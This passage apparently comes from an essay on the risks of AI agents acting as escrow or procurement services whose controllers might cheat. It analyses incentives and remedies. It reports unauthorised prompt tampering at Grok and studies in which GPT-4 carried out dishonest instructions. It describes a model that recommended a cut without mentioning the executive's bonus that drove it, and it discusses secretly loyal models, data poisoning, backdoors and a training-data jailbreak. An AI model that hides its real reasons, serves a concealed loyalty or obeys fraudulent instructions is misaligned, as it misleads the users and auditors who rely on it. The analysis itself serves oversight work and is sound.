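| The supplier of inputs, such as the courier | The facts that reach the agent | Often, but the buyer may be unable to prove it |
| A government with power over any of them | Anything they can change | A shutdown, yes. A secret order, no |

One party can hold several of these positions. In the simplest case, the escrow firm writes the instructions, runs the computers and holds the key.

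The clearest case of someone tampering with a chatbot's instructions happened at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, whose chatbot Grok answers people on X. According to the company statement in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, somebody changed Grok's prompt without permission on 14 May 2025 so that it would give a particular response on a political topic. Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that the person bypassed xAI's review process. The company had blamed another unauthorised change in February, when Grok briefly censored some sources.

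People noticed quickly because Grok posts in public and its answers were bizarre. If an escrow agent were instructed to believe the seller in doubtful cases, each ruling would look reasonable, and each losing buyer would see only their own.

xAI responded by publishing Grok's prompts so that anyone could comment on each change. That did not stop it from making bad changes itself. As The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) records, the company later had to undo some of them. Outsiders also need a way to confirm that the published prompt is the one in use, which is what attestation is for.

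The company that supplies an agent's model can withdraw it. After Musk's SpaceX bought Cursor, a programming tool that ran partly on OpenAI's models, OpenAI decided to stop supplying it because, it said, it had no confidence that SpaceX would keep to the service agreements (Kitson 2026, *OpenAI stops supplying AI models to SpaceX subsidiary Cursor*). An escrow firm could lose its model in the same way because of a dispute between two companies that its customers had never dealt with.

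Governments can act even faster. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes an order that arrived at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, barring foreign nationals from two of the company's newest models. The order did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic disagreed but complied. Because it could not check nationality in real time, it switched the models off for everyone, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The government lifted the order 18 days later.

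Suppose an escrow service had depended on Fable 5 and automatically refunded buyers after thirty days without a ruling. If trades had started at an even rate, 60% of those open on 12 June (18 out of 30 days' worth) would have reached their deadline during the ban. Any seller in that group who had shipped a machine but was still waiting for a ruling would have lost both the machine and the 100. Pausing the deadline whenever the agent is offline would protect sellers, but would also let a dishonest host freeze a buyer's money by unplugging the computer.

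Customers could see that the models had become unavailable, but they couldn't see everything that had changed by the time the models returned. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports that it was unclear what Anthropic had altered to satisfy the government. RANE's *Anthropic to Restore Access to Fable 5 AI Model* (2026) reports that Fable 5 would now fall back to an older model, Opus 4.8, for some routine tasks, including coding. A firm that had tested Fable 5 on a thousand invented disputes would have had to check whether its rulings still came from that model.

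### What cheating costs the controller

Reputation can keep a controller honest in the same way as it keeps a seller honest. Let *G* be what the controller gains by cheating, *q* the chance of being caught, and *V* the value of the future business that the controller would then lose. Cheating doesn't pay as long as

*G* ≤ *qV*.

Suppose the firm collects 20,000 a week in fees and values each week's fees at 1% less than the previous week's. Its future business is then worth 20,000 × (0.99 + 0.99² + …), or about 1.98 million. The table treats all the fees as profit.

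| What the controller could do | Gain | Chance of being caught that deters it |
|---|---|---|
| Steal one escrow | 100 | 0.005% |
| Take a bribe to fix one tender | 500,000 | 25% |
| Run off with every deposit, if the fee is 1% | 8.6 million | None is high enough |

The first row shows why people can leave small sums with large firms. Almost any chance of detection is enough to deter a firm from cheating a single buyer. A bribe for one big tender is much harder to deter, and if half the fees go on costs, the required chance of detection rises from 25% to 50%.

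The result in the last row depends on the size of the fee. At 1%, fees of 20,000 a week mean trades worth 2 million a week, and if the money stays in the account for thirty days, the deposits total about 8.6 million. The firm would gain more by stealing the deposits than by staying in business, even though everyone would know. The fee would have to be about 4.3% for staying in business to be worth more, or just over 1% if the money stayed for only a week. Customers who choose the cheapest escrow firm may therefore be choosing the one with the most to gain by stealing from them, unless a contract limits the firm to paying either the buyer or the seller.

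*V* also depends on whether the controller expects to stay in business. If there is a 10% chance each week that a supplier or a government will shut the firm down, its future business is worth only about 163,000, and even certain detection would not deter it from taking the 500,000 bribe. Money held by a service is therefore at greater risk once the service learns it is about to lose its model.

Sun and colleagues argue that systems that rely on monitoring and punishing cheats work poorly where an occasional payoff is enormous. The paper cites incidents in which people took $20 million by exploiting such a system. It also treats the antitrust case over Google's advertising auctions as a warning, because a long-term reputation was at stake there as well.

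### Enforcers who live on fees

Economists and sociologists have studied private enforcers, including criminal ones, for decades. Diego Gambetta's *The Sicilian Mafia* (1993) quotes a cattle breeder who explained that he expected the butcher to cheat him and the butcher expected the same of him, so both paid a mafioso a percentage to guarantee the sale. Gambetta analyses the Mafia as a business that sells protection to people who can't rely on the state or on one another. He points out that such a business has an interest in preserving some distrust, because people who trust each other wouldn't need to pay for its guarantee.

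An escrow firm has a weaker form of that interest. Once the half-price advance has shown a buyer that a seller is honest, the two may trade directly and stop paying the firm, so a firm that designs its own agent has little reason to include the advance.

In 1990, Paul Milgrom, Douglass North and Barry Weingast modeled how a private judge could enforce deals at the medieval trade fairs of Champagne. Before a deal, a trader pays the judge to find out whether the other trader has any unpaid judgments. A trader who asked first and then got cheated can bring a complaint, and the judge records any cheat who doesn't pay the damages. The judge can't seize anything, but cheats pay because otherwise nobody at the next fair will deal with them.

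That judge could also extort money by threatening to put a false judgment on an honest trader's record. In the model, the fear of losing fees if traders stay away can be enough to deter the judge. Avinash Dixit, in *Lawlessness and Economics* (2004), studied intermediaries who sell information or punishment for profit and found that they must similarly earn enough from honest work to have something to lose. An enforcer who charges little may therefore not be reliable.

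All of this depends on people finding out. *Credible Auctions* (Akbarpour and Li, 2020) shows that the rules of a transaction affect how much an organiser can get away with. The trick described earlier, adding a false bid just below the top one, benefits the auctioneer only when the winner pays the second-highest bid. If winners pay their own bids, the auctioneer gains nothing from the false bid, but bidders must guess how far below their true value to bid. The paper also proves that, under its assumptions, no auction can combine a single round of sealed bids, honest bidding as the best strategy and no safe way for the auctioneer to cheat.

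Escrow rules differ in the same way. A corrupt ruling on quality can pass for a debatable one, so *q* is lower when payment depends on such a ruling than when the agent pays according to the courier's public record.

### Cheating through a machine

People who would not cheat in person sometimes let a machine do it for them. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, had 597 people report ten private die rolls and paid them one cent for each point reported. Some reported the rolls themselves and others had a machine do it. Among those who used the machine, the amount of cheating depended on how they instructed it.

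| How people gave their instructions | Share who stayed honest |
|---|---|
| No machine, reporting in person | 95% |
| Writing out which number to report for each roll | about 75% |
| Choosing example data for the machine to learn from | about 50% |
| Setting a dial between accuracy and profit | about 15% |

A second study, in which people could choose whether to delegate, found much the same. Vaguer instructions made it easier to cheat without spelling out the lie. An escrow manager who would never write "rule against honest buyers" might well tell an agent to keep refunds low. The stated policy should therefore include any goals or targets given to the agent, as well as its rules.

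The AI agents also followed dishonest instructions more often than human agents did. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, a paper from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, reports that GPT-4 carried out 93% of fully dishonest instructions in the die-roll game. Human agents carried out 42%, even though they could earn a bonus for complying. In a tax-reporting game, the figures were 61% and 26%.

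Replacing office staff with an AI agent removes people who might refuse to take part in a fraud. Suppose a manager needs three clerks to go along with one, and each agrees 42% of the time, independently of the others. All three agree only 7% of the time. With one AI agent in their place, the manager succeeds 93% of the time. Real clerks may obey more often than volunteers playing for small sums, since they could lose their jobs, but some also talk to journalists.

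The models in these experiments date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may refuse more. The most effective safeguard was an outright ban on misreporting the rolls, added to the end of each user's instructions. But a controller writes the instructions and can delete the ban.

Köbis and colleagues also let people choose an agent after seeing its past reports. The participants preferred dishonest agents, and they were more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person. This is a reason not to let one side of a trade choose the evaluator. The draft Ethereum standard for escrow lets the client do so.

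A controller may not need to ask for anything improper to influence an agent's advice. So and Imas (2026), in *Loyalty Capture*, had eight models advise an invented company on whether to cut its spending. The chief executive would receive a $250,000 bonus if operating income reached $9.8 million. The forecast was slightly above the target in some trials and $30,000 short in others, where a cut in research or marketing would secure the bonus. All the models were told to be objective. Only two sentences in the system prompt varied, telling the model whether it reported to the chief executive, the board or an outside auditor.

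When the bonus was at risk, models reporting to the chief executive recommended cutting an extra 8.1% of the budget, compared with 4.3% for models reporting to the auditor. The difference of 3.8 percentage points was small and only marginally significant. A follow-up with four of the models gave clearer results. The shift was 12.2 points when the bonus went to the model's own boss and 4.2 when it went to a colleague of the boss. There was no shift for a purchase that didn't affect operating income.

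Three of the eight models showed no significant effect, and most of the eight were well behind today's best models. One example is still worrying. In its reasoning, a model calculated that a cut would earn the chief executive the bonus and wrote that this "should not be the primary driver". It then sent an explanation that recommended the cut without mentioning the bonus. A buyer who read only an escrow agent's published reasons could miss the same kind of influence.

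### Loyalties that nobody declared

Someone could also train a preference into the model. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* defines a secretly loyal model as one that advances a particular actor's interests without telling its operators, auditors or users. The actor might be a state or an executive at the company that built the model. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* includes cases in which the developer doesn't know either, because an outsider tampered with the training data. An escrow agent with a secret loyalty could slightly favor one group of exporters.

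Some of this is already possible. The paper on secret loyalties reports that researchers can train them into open-weight models in a way that tests of the models' answers don't detect. It also reports that one deployed model consulted a particular person's views before answering some political questions. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) cites an experiment in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator planted text in public code repositories that ended up in the training data of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, and users could then bypass its safeguards.

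Banerjee and Aarne distinguish such backdoors, which need a trigger, from a model that schemes for its owner in any situation. They judged that models at the time lacked the intelligence, agency and awareness of their own situation to scheme this way, but might soon acquire them.

An agent with a hidden loyalty must favour somebody in particular, so testers can look for bias by running the same dispute twice and changing only the seller's name. This easily catches a crude bias. But if a favoured seller wins 54% of close disputes instead of 50%, a buyer cannot detect the bias from one lost dispute, and testers need about 2,400 runs under each name for an 80% chance of detecting it. They can afford that for one suspect firm, but testing a register of thousands of firms this way is expensive.

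### Dividing control

Most remedies are meant to prevent any one controller from cheating alone. The simplest is to split the administrator key so that, say, three of five holders must sign any change. If each holder has a 20% chance of being corrupt, independently of the rest, the chance that at least three are corrupt is about 6%. If each has a 60% chance, it rises to 68%, so customers would be safer with a single holder. Splitting a key among local notables therefore makes matters worse where most of them take bribes. The holders should come from elsewhere or have opposing interests, such as a buyers' association and a sellers' association. They also have to understand what they are signing, which the two Drift administrators who approved its takeover did not.

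Running the agent on several hosts' computers, and paying out only when most of them agree, protects against one dishonest or absent host. This works only if the hosts don't collude and each gets its evidence separately. It doesn't protect against the developer. For example, a firm that rented Fable 5 through three different hosts in June 2026 would have lost access through all three.

Open weights solve that problem, because nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have copied. The loss in quality need not be large, since Chinese developers were releasing open-weight models that rivalled Claude Opus 4.8 in mid-2026, according to Axios. But the firm doesn't get the developer's repairs, and the model may have a hidden loyalty that no one has found. A firm in a country that fears Chinese or American influence might hesitate for that reason.

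A panel of models from rival developers would outvote a single disloyal one, but only if the rivals are independent. Two American companies are subject to the same government, and their models may have been trained on the same poisoned web pages, since developers collect much of their training data from public sources. A panel with one American, one Chinese and one European model would be harder to capture, but a forged delivery record could still mislead all three.

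Announcing updates publicly before they take effect, as with the compulsory delay for smart contracts, helps only if somebody reads the notices. A trade association might read them for its members, but a person selling one machine will not.

A bond adds to what the controller can lose, so the condition becomes *G* ≤ *q*(*V* + *B*), where *B* is the size of the bond. If the chance of catching a 500,000 bribe is only 10%, *V* and *B* together have to reach 5 million, so a firm with fees of about 1 million a year would need a bond of about 3 million. Few small firms could raise that. Whoever holds the bond and decides when the firm has forfeited it also becomes another controller.

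Legal liability works like a bond that the firm doesn't have to post in advance. It depends on a court that the firm cannot bribe and assets that the court can reach, and both are missing where people most need the agent. A foreign company with property in a country with good courts is easier to hold liable than a local one. Customers also have reason to read the terms, because a controller can disclaim liability, as the American Arbitration Association does.

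Outside audits raise *q*, but their effect depends on who pays the auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013. Factories there had been choosing and paying the firms that measured their pollution, and those auditors systematically reported emissions just under the legal limit when actual emissions were usually higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and had others recheck a sample of their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited polluted less. An escrow firm that hires its own AI auditor is in the same position as the factories before the experiment. A marketplace or a group of customers could instead pay for the audit and choose the auditor at random.

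### One controller or many corrupt officials

Even an agent with a dishonest controller might be better than what people have now. In 1993 Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny explained why several corrupt officials can do more damage than one. Suppose 100 firms each want to open a shop, and the value of doing so ranges evenly from 0 to 100. If a single corrupt official controls the permit, the most profitable bribe is 50, and the 50 firms with the most to gain pay it. If a firm needs permits from four officials who set their bribes separately, each charges 20, so the total is 80 and only 20 shops open. Each official ignores the bribes that the other three lose when a higher bribe drives firms away. Replacing all four with one agent would more than double the number of shops, even if its controller were just as greedy.

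One agent is also easier to inspect than many officials. Inspectors who can make ten visits a year would see only 1% of a thousand officials, but they could examine a single agent ten times. They could also test it on the same case under different names, and it could not change its behaviour for inspections unless someone had built it to recognise them.

A corrupt controller, however, affects every case at once. Suppose each of a thousand officials has a 10% chance of being corrupt, and the agent's controller has a 5% chance. On average, the agent halves the number of people who get cheated. But someone turned away by one official can often try another, whereas the agent has a 5% chance of cheating everybody and leaving them nowhere else to go. A corrupt controller with every firm's accounts on file might also ask each firm for nearly all that its permit is worth, rather than a flat bribe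 of 50.

The honesty condition deters an escrow firm from cheating because buyers can take their business elsewhere. Firms that bid for government contracts have no other government to sell to, so a procurement agent's controller keeps the same users however it behaves. For that controller *V* is close to zero, and any deterrent has to come from outside. In Albania, prosecutors from outside AKSHI, the agency behind Diella, brought the action against its head.
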